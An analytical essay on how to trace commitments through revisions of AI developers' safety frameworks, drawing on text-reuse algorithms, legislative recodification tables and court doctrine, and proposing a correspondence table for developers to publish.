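The case for redlines is that a full comparison of the two texts will mark an awkward change that a developer could leave out of a changelog. Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change with its direction, and he argues that a redline satisfies this duty "mechanically". His own trace suggests that a redline satisfies only part of the duty, because it marks a corrected comma and a weaker safeguard the same way and doesn't indicate direction. Zhu recognises the problem and warns that a developer could comply in form alone by marking every edit without flagging the material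 ones.

This objection is minor for a light revision. If a redline strikes out "six months" and inserts "twelve months" in the same sentence, the reader can see that reviews may become less frequent. The fifteen marked passages in version 3.1 would not take long to read. The developer should still explain which changes it considers important, but a careful reader could judge their importance without that explanation.

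Redlines are much harder to interpret when passages have moved. Suppose a developer deletes "We will review our safeguards every six months" from page 4 and inserts "The safety team will reassess protective measures annually" on page 19. The redline shows both edits, but readers must connect the two sentences to see that the review has become less frequent.

Even a complete redline doesn't mark every place where a change takes effect. If a developer narrows the definition of "frontier model" on page 2, every later rule about frontier models covers less, although the wording of those rules stays the same. Readers have to work out this effect themselves because the redline marks only the definition, much as the Ramseyer print left out the new closing date for the memorial commission.

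A redline from version 2.2 to 3.0 would therefore have been less useful than the redline for version 3.1. Anyone can make one from the public texts, but it would probably resemble Word's version of the Colorado bill, with most of the old policy struck out and most of the new one marked as an insertion. Anthropic's staff could have noted where they had put each old provision and which ones they had meant to drop, which outsiders can't reliably work out from the texts.

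## Finding counterparts with text-reuse detection

Political scientists use text-reuse detection to find passages that two documents share, even when the passages appear in different places or some of the words have changed. They developed these methods for bills, and comparing versions of a reorganized safety policy poses much the same problem.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, the US health-care law also known as Obamacare, shows why researchers needed text-reuse detection methods. Its bill, HR 3590, began as a few pages about mortgage subsidies for members of the armed forces. The Senate replaced the whole text with 906 pages on health care. Following HR 3590 through Congress reveals little about where the law's provisions came from, because legislators had developed most of them in other bills that never passed.

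The official list of related bills was not much help either. Of the thirteen bills it listed for the Act, five were not sources of anything in it, including two about mortgage subsidies.

### Tracing the Affordable Care Act

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, traced policy ideas instead of bills. They defined a policy idea as statutory language that specifies what a government, company or citizen can or cannot do. They treated two bills as related if a section of one shared a policy idea with a section of the other.

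Wilkerson and colleagues studied every published version of every bill from the Congress of 2009–10, a total of 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills. These contained 119,704 distinct sections, which make about 7.2 billion possible pairs. To reduce that number, they looked for runs of ten words that occurred in both sections of a pair. They discarded very common runs and kept only pairs with at least five runs in common. Fourteen identical words in a row are enough, since they contain five overlapping runs of ten. This left 1.6 million pairs, and an alignment algorithm then found and scored the text that each pair shared.

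A high score can come from boilerplate, so three annotators read a sample of 3,400 alignments involving the Act. They found a shared policy idea in only about 16%. The largest group of alignments was boilerplate, such as standard language setting up a commission or requiring a report. Wilkerson and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns categories from examples, on the annotators' labels and used it to remove boilerplate. They then chose the cutoff score that best separated shared ideas from everything else.

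On test data, the method found 97.3% of the shared ideas that annotators had found (its recall), and 65% of the matches it reported were correct (its precision). Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the classifier had missed. Wilkerson and colleagues then labelled more boilerplate to improve the classifier and required each match to contain "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended".

The improved method matched 312 of the Act's 432 substantive sections to sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law themselves. No Republican supported the Act, but Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of those earlier bills.

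One match concerned breaks for nursing mothers at work. It covered only 59% of the section in the earlier bill and 55% of the section in the Act, so a comparison of whole sections might have missed it. The earlier bill required an employer to "make reasonable efforts to provide" a private place other than a bathroom, but the Act dropped the words about reasonable efforts and required the employer to provide one. The algorithm found the matching text, but a person had to read it to see that the duty had become stronger.

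The study's results don't carry over directly to safety policies. Its recall figure covers only passages that passed the ten-word filter, so it doesn't measure how many ideas the method missed because a drafter had rewritten them. Its idea of boilerplate would also cause trouble, because a rule that requires a report or sets up a committee may be peripheral to a health-care law but can be one of the main commitments in a safety framework.

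### Tracing state bills

Legislators in US states often copy bills from other states or from lobbying groups, which circulate model legislation for that purpose. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* searches for such copies among more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 pieces of model legislation. A search engine first picks the 100 texts most similar to a given document, and the tool then aligns the document with each of them word by word.

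*The Legislative Influence Detector* (Burgess, Giraudy and colleagues, 2016) reports that its tool found 45,405 cases of reuse between bills and 14,137 between model legislation and bills. In one case, a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill matched a 2012 Louisiana bill almost perfectly. Most of the differences were misspellings or formatting, such as "16" for "sixteen".

The tool counts only exact word matches, so it treats "16" and "sixteen" as different, and a drafter can escape detection by rewriting the text. Its project page describes no separate step for removing boilerplate. Users choose a minimum score and review the matches themselves. The project team got a decent set of matches by keeping only scores above 100, but warned that raising the minimum excludes more real matches along with false ones.

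In *Text as Policy* (2018), Linder, Desmarais and colleagues used the same collection of state bills to measure how similar two bills' policies are. They aligned each bill with the 500 most similar ones and obtained about 225 million alignments, of which about 1.3 million scored above 100.

Instead of removing boilerplate, Linder and colleagues reduced its score. They compared the wording of each alignment with that of 1,000 others chosen at random, measured each similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and took the average:

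> adjusted score = original score × (1 − average similarity)

An alignment with a score of 50 and an average similarity of 0.4 would have its score reduced to 30. This method needs no hand-labelled examples, and it can treat wording as partly procedural. It is probably also the safer approach for a safety policy, since a sentence the developer repeats in every section may still be a commitment.

To test their scores, Linder and colleagues took 1,000 bills from tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by subject. If two bills from different states had a score above 100, they were very likely to be in the same table. But most pairs from the same table scored much lower, so recall at that threshold was close to zero.

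This is compatible with the 97.3% that Wilkerson and colleagues reported, because they tested whether passages with shared wording also shared an idea. Linder and colleagues instead started with bills on the same subject and found that most did not share wording. A reader looking for the counterpart of a rewritten provision is closer to the second situation, and should expect text-reuse detection to miss many matches.

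### The Smith–Waterman algorithm

All three projects used an algorithm that Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 for comparing molecular sequences. It fills in a table, much as the method behind a redline does. It can compare texts character by character, as in the study by Wilkerson and colleagues, or word by word.

Let M(*i*, *j*) be the best score for any alignment that ends at old word *i* and new word *j*. In a simple version of the algorithm, it is the largest of these four numbers:

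- M(*i*−1, *j*−1) + 2 if the two words are the same, or M(*i*−1, *j*−1) − 1 if they differ
- M(*i*−1, *j*) − 1, which leaves a gap opposite the old word
- M(*i*, *j*−1) − 1, which leaves a gap opposite the new word
- 0, which abandons the alignment so that another can start

Every value beyond the edge of the table is zero. The highest value in the table is the score of the best alignment, and the program works back from it until it reaches a zero to find which words belong to that alignment.

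The zero in the list makes the alignment local. Unrelated text before or after the shared passage doesn't lower the score, so the program can find one copied paragraph in a 900-page bill. The program also compares each old provision with each new one separately, so it doesn't matter where a provision has moved. Word order still matters within a provision. If a drafter swaps the two halves of a sentence, the program will usually align only one of them.

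A threshold from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, covers models that speed up AI research and shows how the scoring works. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the definition ends "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), it ends "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".

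The first six words match and score 12 points. The table shows the calculation from the sixth word onwards, with the old text in the rows, the new text in the columns and the best alignment in bold.

| | accelerating | from | historical | rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **accelerating** | **12** | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| **e.g.** | **11** | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| **2x** | **10** | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| **from** | 9 | **12** | 11 | 10 |
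| **2020-2024** | 8 | 11 | **11** | 10 |
| **rates** | 7 | 10 | 10 | **13** |

The gaps opposite "e.g." and "2x" lower the score from 12 to 10. The match on "from" raises it to 12, the mismatch between "2020-2024" and "historical" lowers it to 11, and the match on "rates" raises it to a final score of 13. The highest possible score is 18, because the new text has nine words.

The program has found the right counterpart, but Google has removed both the multiple and the baseline years. The "2x" was only an example, but it was the only indication of how much acceleration would count. The score doesn't reflect the greater importance of these words, since deleting any two neighbouring words from the middle of the phrase and replacing a third would have lowered it about as much.

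Another change doesn't affect the score. The old definition begins with a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and the new one with a model that "has been used" to do so. A model that could accelerate AI development, but that nobody had yet used that way, might have met the old definition and not the new. If the program compares the full definitions, the best alignment starts at "has" and scores 27 out of 32. The missing "can or" lies outside the alignment, so it doesn't lower the score.

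The filters and minimum scores from the studies of bills would reject this match. The two full definitions share thirteen consecutive words, which contain four ten-word runs, but Wilkerson and colleagues required five. A score of 100 on the Legislative Influence Detector's scale requires at least 50 matching words, more than either definition contains. These settings suit long sections and huge collections. Two versions of a safety policy are short enough for a program to compare every pair of provisions, so the filter is unnecessary. Dividing each score by the highest possible score would also allow a fairer comparison between short and long provisions.

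Text-reuse detection works best when the developer moves and renames a provision but keeps its wording. Version 3.0 of Google's framework has an exploratory section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. There, "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1" describes a model that understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough that it might undermine human control. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), this level appears in a different section as "Stealth and Situational Awareness". Its 46-word definition is the same except that "work out" has become "discover", so it scores 86 out of 90.

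Even this match doesn't show whether the provision has the same effect. The definition hardly changed, but the obligation attached to it became much firmer. Google called the misalignment section "illustrative only" in version 3.0, but in version 3.1 it promises periodic risk assessments for any model that reaches the level.

### Matching by meaning

Word alignment fails when the developer rewrites a provision throughout. In the redline example where a review of "safeguards" every six months became an annual reassessment of "protective measures", the old and new sentences share only the word "will", so they score 2. The Legislative Influence Detector's developers wanted to give credit for synonyms, which would help here. A program can also compare whole sentences by meaning.

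The usual way to do this is with sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a sentence. Developers train the model so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then compares two lists, *u* and *v*, by their cosine similarity:

> similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers: (3, 4) for the old review clause, (4, 3) for the new one, and (4, −3) for an unrelated clause about staff training. All three lists have length 5. The similarity between the two review clauses is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96, while that between the old review clause and the training clause is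 (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0.

Linder and colleagues also used cosine similarity, but on word counts, so two texts that shared no words would score zero. Embeddings can score "safeguards" and "protective measures" as similar, so they are useful for finding candidates that word alignment misses.

Embeddings are less useful for deciding whether a candidate is right. Two sentences about the same subject can have similar embeddings even if one requires a test and the other an essay. Changing a number, or "will" to "may", can have little effect on the similarity because most of the sentence still means the same. In a safety policy, where nearly every sentence is about models, risks and safeguards, many unrelated pairs may look fairly similar. The order of the candidates is therefore more informative than their similarity scores.

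A language model can also read two passages and judge whether they correspond. Zhu had a model code 710 commitments, then reviewed 244 of the results individually and changed the outcome (such as "weakened" or "removed") in four. This correction rate of under 2% is not an independent error rate, because Zhu could see the model's answers and had designed the coding rules. In three further runs, the model's outcomes agreed closely with one another, at 0.90 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model could still have made the same mistakes each time.

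### Choosing matches together

Once a program has a similarity for every pair, it still has to choose which pairs to link. Picking them one at a time can go wrong. Suppose an old version has provisions A and B, the new version has X and Y, and the similarities are as follows:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| **B** | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A program that matches the most similar pair first will link A to X. If each provision can have only one counterpart, B is left with Y, and the total similarity is 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10. Linking A to Y and B to X instead gives 0.85 + 0.80 = 1.65, because A's similarity falls by only 0.05 while B's rises by 0.60.

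The difference matters because a program normally links two provisions only if their similarity meets a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.50, taking the best pair first leaves B without a counterpart, so the comparison shows B as deleted and Y as added. The better assignment shows no deletion.

Choosing the links that give the highest total similarity, while using each provision at most once, is called the assignment problem. A rewrite as large as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has far too many possible combinations of links to try each one, but a computer can find the best combination almost instantly with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s.

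But the highest total is only as good as the rule that each provision has one counterpart. Suppose the four provisions are these:

- **Old A:** "We will test every new model for biological and cyber risks."
- **Old B:** "Outside biologists will help design our tests for biological risks."
- **New X:** "We will test every new model for biological risks, using tests that outside biologists helped to design."
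- **New Y:** "We will test every new model for cyber risks."

The developer has split A between X and Y and merged B into X. The correct matching has three links (A–X, A–Y and B–X), but a one-to-one assignment can have only two. The assignment with the highest total leaves out A–X. A reader who relied on it would compare A only with Y, the new rule on cyber risks, and might report that the developer no longer promises to test every model for biological risks.

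The simplest remedy is to keep every pair above a minimum similarity. With a minimum of 0.50, this gives exactly the three correct links. But it can also suggest mergers that never happened. Version 3.0 of Google's framework has a second level for instrumental reasoning, at which a model might undermine human control even while Google monitors its outputs. Level 2's definition begins with the same eleven words as Level 1's and ends in much the same way, so a program could easily link both levels to the one that replaced them in version 3.1. The new definition closely follows Level 1 and doesn't mention monitored outputs. A one-to-one assignment would link it to Level 1 and leave Level 2 without a counterpart, which seems the better result.

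Neither rule works for every revision, because similarity alone doesn't distinguish a merger from two old provisions that happen to resemble the same new one. A program can use the best assignment to suggest a first set of links, but it should also show the reader the other strong candidates.

### From candidates to decisions

For a safety policy, the program should therefore look for possible counterparts, and a reader should choose among them.

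1. **Divide both versions into provisions.** Include footnotes, tables and definitions, since a rule may have moved into one of them. Keep companion documents in a separate list, so that a relocation doesn't look like a move within the framework.

2. **Let the program suggest candidates.** For each old provision, it can list the five new ones with the highest alignment scores and the five with the most similar embeddings. It should also search in the other direction, from each new provision to the old ones, because this makes mergers easier to see. For the 69 commitments in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the search from old to new gives a reader at most 690 pairs to check instead of more than four thousand.

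3. **Let a reader decide.** The reader compares the subject and function of each pair in context and may accept one candidate, several or none. A high score is a reason to look at a pair, and a low one is no reason to reject it. In an accepted pair, the reader should also check the words outside the alignment, where a change such as the loss of "can or" may be hiding.

4. **Search again before calling anything deleted.** If no candidate is right, the reader should look for the provision under other names and in other words, read the new sections on the same subject, and check the definitions, the changelog and any companion documents. A provision that still has no counterpart can then count as deleted from the documents searched.

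The reader should also test the program on the policy in question, because error rates from bills may not apply. The reader can choose twenty old provisions at random and find their counterparts by reading the whole new version, without looking at the program's suggestions. If the program's lists contain only fifteen of the twenty counterparts, the lists are too short or the similarity measures are too weak, and the second search will have to find many more counterparts.

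## How legislatures record and interpret reorganized law

When a legislature reorganizes a body of law, its drafters usually publish a table showing where each old provision went. Courts presume that the reorganization did not change the law's meaning unless the legislature clearly intended a change. AI developers could easily publish similar tables, but the presumption is much harder to apply to a company's policy.

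### Recodification

Recodification means rearranging and rewording existing law without intending to change what it requires. Legislatures recodify because statutes accumulate over decades in different styles, sometimes under awkward numbers such as 16 U.S.C. 460zzz-7.

That number refers to a section in Title 16 of the United States Code, which arranges the general and permanent federal laws by subject. Half of the Code's 54 titles are compilations, in which editors have arranged Acts that Congress passed separately. The original Acts remain the law, and their wording prevails if the Code differs. Congress has enacted the other 27 titles, known as positive law titles, as statutes, and repealed the Acts they replace.

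A mistake in a positive law title, unlike one in a compilation, can therefore change the law. *Positive Law Codification* (2026), a presentation by the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which maintains the Code for the House of Representatives, reports that Congress restated all its laws in 1874, repealed the originals, and found numerous errors in the result. The House passed a similar restatement in the early 1920s, but the Senate objected to repealing the underlying laws, so the first edition of the Code, in 1926, was only a compilation.

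### A pure move

In 2014, the Code's editors moved federal voting law from Title 2, on Congress, and Title 42, on public health and welfare, into a new Title 52. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel describes such projects as moving provisions within the Code without changing the statutory text.

One of the provisions was section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting. It went from section 1973 of Title 42 to section 10301 of Title 52. These rows come from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *United States Code Editorial Reclassification Table Title 52*, with the names of the Acts in place of their official citations:

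| Former classification | New classification | Provision of law |
|---|---|---|
| 2:431 | 52:30101 | Federal Election Campaign Act, § 301 |
| 42:1973 | 52:10301 | Voting Rights Act, § 2 |
| 42:1973a | 52:10302 | Voting Rights Act, § 3 |
| 42:1973b | 52:10303 | Voting Rights Act, § 4 |
| 42:1973c | 52:10304 | Voting Rights Act, § 5 |
| 42:1973f | 52:10305 | Voting Rights Act, § 8 |

The last column contains a stable identifier. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act was still section 2 after the transfer, so citations to it by that name did not have to change. A safety framework normally has no such identifier. If a developer moves section 4.2 to section 7.1, "section 4.2" then refers to a different provision or to none.

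The editors also left a note at each old section number, so a reader following an old citation can tell whether the provision was moved or repealed. In *Title 42* of the United States Code, section 1973 now contains only the word "Transferred" and a pointer to Title 52. Sections 1973d and 1973e, which fall in the gap between the last two rows of the table, have the word "Repealed" and a reference to the 2006 law that repealed them.

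### Tables for splits, mergers and repeals

Larger reorganizations need a table that can show more than one-to-one moves. Congress recodified federal criminal law as Title 18 in 1948. The disposition table in the United States Code (2011) lists the sections of the old Title 18 in order, with the destination of each. The first two columns below reproduce some of its rows, and the third labels each row with the kind of correspondence used for safety policies.

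| Former section | New section | Kind of correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| 461 | 1115 | One-to-one |
| 464 | 81, 1363 | Many-to-many, with 465 |
| 465 | 81, 1363 | Many-to-many, with 464 |
| 467 | 662, 3435 | Split |
| 499, 500 | 969 | Merger |
| 508, 511–518 | Rep. | Repealed, no counterpart |
| 536 | T. 50 § 42 | Transferred to another title |

The table shows whether an old section has a successor, but not whether the successor is as strong. For example, it shows that old sections 499 and 500 both went into section 969, but a reader has to compare the texts to find out whether section 969 covers everything the two old sections did.

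When an old provision is missing from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Table I—Revised Titles*, the gap indicates that Congress repealed it or that the editors omitted it from the Code. The people who reorganized the law can give a gap that meaning, but an outsider comparing two safety policies can't.

Newer disposition tables are more explicit about what happened to each provision. The 2026 presentation lists "restated", "repealed as obsolete", "repealed as unnecessary", "omitted but not repealed" and "previously repealed" as the usual entries. NMOneSource's *Table of Abbreviations* makes similar distinctions for New Mexico state laws, with separate codes for provisions that are obsolete, omitted, recompiled, repealed and re-enacted, or repealed by implication.

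Disposition tables map old provisions to new ones. US drafters also prepare tables that map new provisions to old ones, traditionally called derivation tables. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's public guide, *Positive Law Codification*, calls the current form of these a source credit table. For each section of the new title, the table lists the former section and every Act that made or amended it. A revision note below the table explains any change of wording that needs explaining. Readers can use the disposition table to find where an old rule they relied on has gone, and the source credit table to find where a new rule came from.

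The United Kingdom uses clearer names for the same pair of tables. An Act that consolidates earlier Acts usually comes with a table of destinations, which maps old provisions to new ones, and a table of origins, which maps new provisions to old ones.

The European Union distinguishes codification, which restates the law without changing its substance, from recasting, which restates some provisions and amends others in a single new act. A recast directive normally ends with a correlation table that matches the articles of the old directive to those of the new one. A recast is the closest legal parallel to a new version of a safety framework, because most new versions also mix old rules with changed ones. A 2001 agreement between the EU's institutions requires the European Commission to identify and justify each substantive amendment in a recast. Lawyers from the Parliament, the Council and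 the Commission then check that the proposal contains no other substantive amendments. No AI developer's revision has gone through a comparable published check.

### Identifiers that stay with a provision

A table records one reorganization. To follow a provision through several, a drafter can attach an identifier that doesn't depend on its current number.

Akoma Ntoso, an international standard for marking up legal documents so that computers can process them, tracks renumbered provisions with two identifiers. The eId gives a provision's place in a particular version, so it changes when the provision gets a new number. The wId keeps the provision's original identifier. If section 7 of an Act becomes section 9, its eId changes from `sec_7` to `sec_9` and its wId remains `sec_7`. A program can then find the same provision in both versions without comparing their text.

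The standard also defines separate types for changes to a text, including "renumbering", "split" and "join" as well as insertion, repeal and substitution. A provision's identifier can't always show its full history. When a drafter merges sections 7 and 8, the new section can have only one wId, so the record of the join has to show that it came from both.

An identifier of this kind shows which provisions the drafter regarded as the same, but it does not guarantee that they have the same effect. A drafter could keep `sec_7` on a clause while changing "must" to "may", and a program that compared only identifiers would report no change.

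### The presumption of no change

Courts can infer from new wording in an ordinary amendment that the legislature meant to change the law, but US courts presume that new wording in a recodification was not meant to change it. Without this presumption, every improvement in style would give lawyers a reason to reopen settled questions.

Congress sometimes writes the presumption against substantive change into the recodification. When it enacted Title 31 (money and finance) in 1982, it declared that the new sections restated the old laws "without substantive change" and that nobody may construe them as changing the substance of those laws. The declaration appears in the notes of the United States Code (2008).

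The U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on this presumption in *Finley v. United States* (1989). A woman whose husband and two of her children had died in a plane crash sued the federal government over the runway lights at a San Diego airfield. She wanted to add claims against the city and the local power company to the same federal case. The statute had once given federal courts jurisdiction over "any claim against the United States", but Congress changed this to "civil actions on claims against the United States" in a general revision in 1948. She argued that the new words covered the whole civil action, including other defendants, as long as it contained a claim against the government.

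The Court disagreed, five to four. It would not infer that Congress had meant to change the effect of a law it was revising and consolidating "unless such intention is clearly expressed". New rules of procedure also explained the rewording. They had recently adopted "civil action" as the standard term, and the revisers had inserted it throughout the provisions on jurisdiction. In 1990 Congress overrode the result of the case by passing a statute that allows such additional claims, but the presumption remained in place.

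The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fourco Glass Co. v. Transmirra Products Corp.* (1957) applied the presumption to a split. The 1948 revisers divided an old section on patent lawsuits into two, one on where a patent owner could sue and one on serving legal papers. They also changed the wording from the district where the defendant was an "inhabitant" to the district where it "resides". Another section of the revised code treated a corporation as resident wherever it did business. If that definition applied to patent cases, a patent owner could sue Fourco, a West Virginia company, in New York.

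The Court held that it did not apply. In 1942 it had ruled that the old patent section stood alone, so the only question was whether the revision had changed this. Dividing one section into two did not in itself change its scope. According to the committee reports, the revisers' notes explained every change in the text. The notes treated "inhabitant" and "resident" as synonyms and mentioned no change of substance.

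A federal appeals court took the same approach to an outdated label in *United States v. Standard Accident Insurance Company* (1960). According to the decision as reproduced by OpenJurist, codifiers had dropped "of the Treasury" from a phrase about accounting officers after a new agency took over the function. The court refused to conclude that the phrase now covered accounting officers throughout the government, because the codifiers had reason enough to remove words that were no longer accurate.

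### Limits of the presumption

Clear language overrides the presumption, even in a revision that mostly restates the law. In *Finley*, the Court pointed to another provision of the 1948 revision, which expanded federal jurisdiction over certain claims of unfair competition. Congress had expressed that change in "wording that could not be mistaken", and the chief reviser had listed it among a dozen major changes of law. The presumption can therefore work in a revision that both restates and reforms the law, provided that the drafters make the reforms plain.

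It also depends on the quality of the evidence about what the drafters intended. Justice Harlan dissented in *Fourco* because he believed that the revisers' notes were unclear and that the majority had given them too much weight. Congress later reworded the general definition of corporate residence, and for some 25 years the appeals court for patent cases applied the new definition to the patent section. According to PLI's *Supreme Court reverses 25 years of Federal Circuit patent venue law*, the Supreme Court then ruled that the general definition still did not apply to that section, as it had held in *Fourco*.

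British law has a narrower rule about references. Under the *Interpretation Act 1978, Section 17* (1978), when Parliament repeals a provision and re-enacts it, "with or without modification", references to the old provision in other legislation become references to the new one. Regulations made under the old provision also continue if a minister could have made them under the new one.

But section 17 does not require anyone to read the re-enacted provision with its old meaning. It applies even when Parliament has modified the provision, so a reference can survive while the rule it points to changes. It does not apply if "the contrary intention appears", and Parliament has expressly excluded this part of it from many later Acts, including the Charities Act 2011 and the Sentencing Act 2020. Before anyone can redirect a reference, they also have to decide which new provision re-enacts the old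 one.

### A provision that vanished from the Code

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a missing provision has been repealed. In 1916 Congress allowed national banks in places with no more than 5,000 inhabitants to sell insurance. The rule appeared in early editions of the Code as section 92 of Title 12. The editors of the 1952 edition left it out, with a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918, and later editors did the same. Yet banking regulators kept treating it as law, and Congress amended it in 1982.

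The question reached the courts after a regulator allowed a bank to sell insurance nationwide from its branch in Banks, Oregon, a town of 489 people. In *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) held unanimously that Congress had never repealed section 92. Title 12 was a compilation, so its editors could not repeal a law by omitting it, and whether section 92 was still in force depended on the Acts themselves.

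The answer depended on where Congress had put the rule in 1916. If the rule was in a section on bank debts, Congress had removed it in 1918 by rewriting that section without it. If it was in the Federal Reserve Act, the 1918 law had not affected it. The quotation marks in the 1916 Act suggested that the rule was in the section on debts, but the Court concluded from the statutes' structure, language and subject matter that the marks were a clerical error and the rule belonged to the Federal Reserve Act. Editors had mistaken the rule's place and so reported a deletion that never happened, and the mistake was corrected four decades later through a lawsuit.

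Unlike the Code, a new version of a safety framework normally replaces the earlier text completely, so no original remains in force behind it. If a promise is missing from the new version, readers can't assume that it survives as section 92 did, unless the developer also made the promise in another document that it has not withdrawn. If a promise is missing only from a changelog or summary, that is as weak a sign of deletion as omission from the Code was, because the framework itself may still contain it.

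### Applying the presumption to company policies

When courts read a recodification, they treat a reworded provision as unchanged in substance unless the legislature clearly announced a change. This presumption is reasonable because of the conditions under which legislatures recodify. Developers revise their policies under very different conditions, so the same reasoning does not support applying it to a reorganized safety framework.

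The declared purpose of a recodification is to restate the law. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, announced that they were changing their policies when they released version 3.0 and version 2 respectively. Anthropic presented version 3.1 as clarification and tidying up, which is closer to a recodification, but Zhu found four changes in it that weakened a commitment. Even a developer's explicit statement that its own policy has changed little is therefore weak evidence.

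Another condition is that the drafters don't set the policy. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel must preserve the "understood policy, intent, and purpose" of Congress. It prefers relatively uncontroversial areas of law, and it asks agencies, congressional committees and outside experts to comment on its drafts. If its new wording seems to change a rule, the change is more likely to be a mistake than a decision. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI assigns its revisions to a body that may restate the policy but not alter it. Each company can change the policy when it rewrites the text, so a weaker word may well be deliberate.

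Finally, a court can settle doubts, and its ruling binds everyone. Fourco could not be sued in New York under the new definition, whatever the other side thought the revised code meant. A disputed passage in an AI safety policy might reach a court because of the legal duties that now apply to some frameworks, but for most passages nobody has the authority to decide whether the old meaning still applies. The developer interprets its own policy and can revise it again if it dislikes the interpretation.

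The major rewrites by Anthropic and OpenAI thus meet none of the three conditions, and version 3.1 partly meets the first. The presumption discourages legislatures from quietly weakening a law, because courts will enforce the old meaning unless the legislature announces a change. It would not put the same pressure on AI developers, because without a court it would affect only the reader. Suppose a developer changes "We will test models every six months" to "We will test models regularly". A reader who presumed that the meaning was the same would credit the developer with a six-month schedule that it no longer has to follow.

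The courts' rule for ordinary amendments is a better default for safety policies. If the words have changed, the reader should interpret the new words as written. If only the place or heading has changed, and the definitions and surrounding rules are the same, the reader has no reason to infer a change of substance, even without a special presumption. When a developer describes a particular edit as a clarification, the reader can also fairly hold the developer to the old meaning and ask for a correction if the new text is weaker, but should record the weaker wording too.

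### A correspondence table for safety frameworks

The tables, unlike the presumption, need no court or independent drafting office. A developer could publish a correspondence table with each new version. For the five-clause example, it might look like this:

| Permanent ID | Old place | New place | What happened | Effect on the commitment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Clause 1 | Clause 4 | Moved | None | Groups governance rules at the end |
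| P2 | Clause 2 | Clause 1 | Kept | None | – |
| P3 | Clause 3 | Clause 2 | Merged with P4 | None | Puts rules on weights together |
| P4 | Clause 4 | Clause 2 | Merged with P3 | Weaker: no approved list required | Allows other kinds of access control |
| P5 | Clause 5 | Clause 3 | Threshold renamed | None: same definition | Clearer name |

Like the name "section 2 of the Voting Rights Act", the permanent ID lets readers follow a commitment through later versions. After a split, each new provision should get its own ID and a note of its parent. When a provision has moved to a companion document, the "new place" column should name the document as well as the clause. A dropped provision should keep its row, with "none" as its new place. New provisions need rows too, with "none" as their old place, so that readers can also use the table to look up where a provision came from.

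The effects column goes further than a disposition table, which leaves changes of wording to the revision notes. It is also where a developer has the most reason to describe its changes favorably. The developer in the example might enter "none" for P4, but anyone could check that specific claim by reading two sentences. Without the table, a reader would first have to discover that the two sentences correspond.

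The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *United States Code Editorial Classification Change Table* is a precedent for the column of reasons, since it cites the public law that prompted each transfer. A developer could instead cite a test result, an incident or a new legal duty. "Simplification" would be a poor reason to list for a provision that had become weaker.

A developer's first table would probably contain mistakes. At the start of the 1926 Code, the chairman of the responsible House committee asked readers to "Scrutinize it. Test it" and report any omission. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel still prepares follow-up bills to correct errors in earlier codifications. A developer could publish its table with the draft of a new version and invite corrections before that version takes effect.

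Making the table would be modest work for the people who wrote the revision. Even for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, it would have needed only one row for each of the 69 old commitments and one for each new commitment.

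## When a moved provision counts as preserved, weakened or deleted

The effects column of a correspondence table records how each move changed the commitment, including what the developer must now do and who can hold the developer to it. A reader can find what the developer must do by comparing the two texts. Who can hold the developer to it needs a separate check, because a clause can move word for word into a document that nobody outside the company checks.

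### What the developer must still do

The situation test compares an old provision with the new policy:

1. List the situations in which the old provision required something, and what it required in each.
2. For each situation, ask whether the new policy requires at least as much.
3. If it does in all of them, the revision preserved the provision. If it does in some, the revision weakened it. If it does in none, the revision deleted it.

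"At least as much" needs an exact meaning. For a situation *s*, let O(*s*) be the set of actions that would have satisfied the old provision, and N(*s*) the set that would satisfy the new policy. The new policy requires at least as much in *s* if every action in N(*s*) is also in O(*s*):

> N(*s*) ⊆ O(*s*)

Suppose an old rule gave the safety officer ten days to report a security breach and the new rule gives five. Every report that meets the new deadline also meets the old one, so the condition holds. If the old rule gave five days and the new one ten, the condition would fail, because a report on day eight would meet the new deadline but miss the old one.

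An old provision with several requirements needs a separate line for each. Suppose a developer had to hire two outside testers for every release and now has to hire one. If the rule is compared as a whole, the test would wrongly call it deleted, because the new rule requires less for every release. If each tester has a separate line, the result is "weakened".

Vague wording is harder. Here a developer merges two clauses and uses one adverb for both:

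- **Old clause A:** "We will test every model in use every quarter."
- **Old clause B:** "We will regularly review reports of misuse."
- **New clause:** "We will regularly test every model in use and review reports of misuse."

Clause B survives intact. The result for clause A depends on "regularly", which the new policy doesn't define.

| Situation | Old clause A | New clause, if "regularly" means at least once a year | New clause, if it means at any steady interval |
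|---|---|---|---|
| Three months since the last test | Test due | No test due | No test due |
| Twelve months since the last test | Test due | Test due | Possibly no test due |
| The developer wants to stop testing for good | Must keep testing | Must keep testing | Must keep testing |

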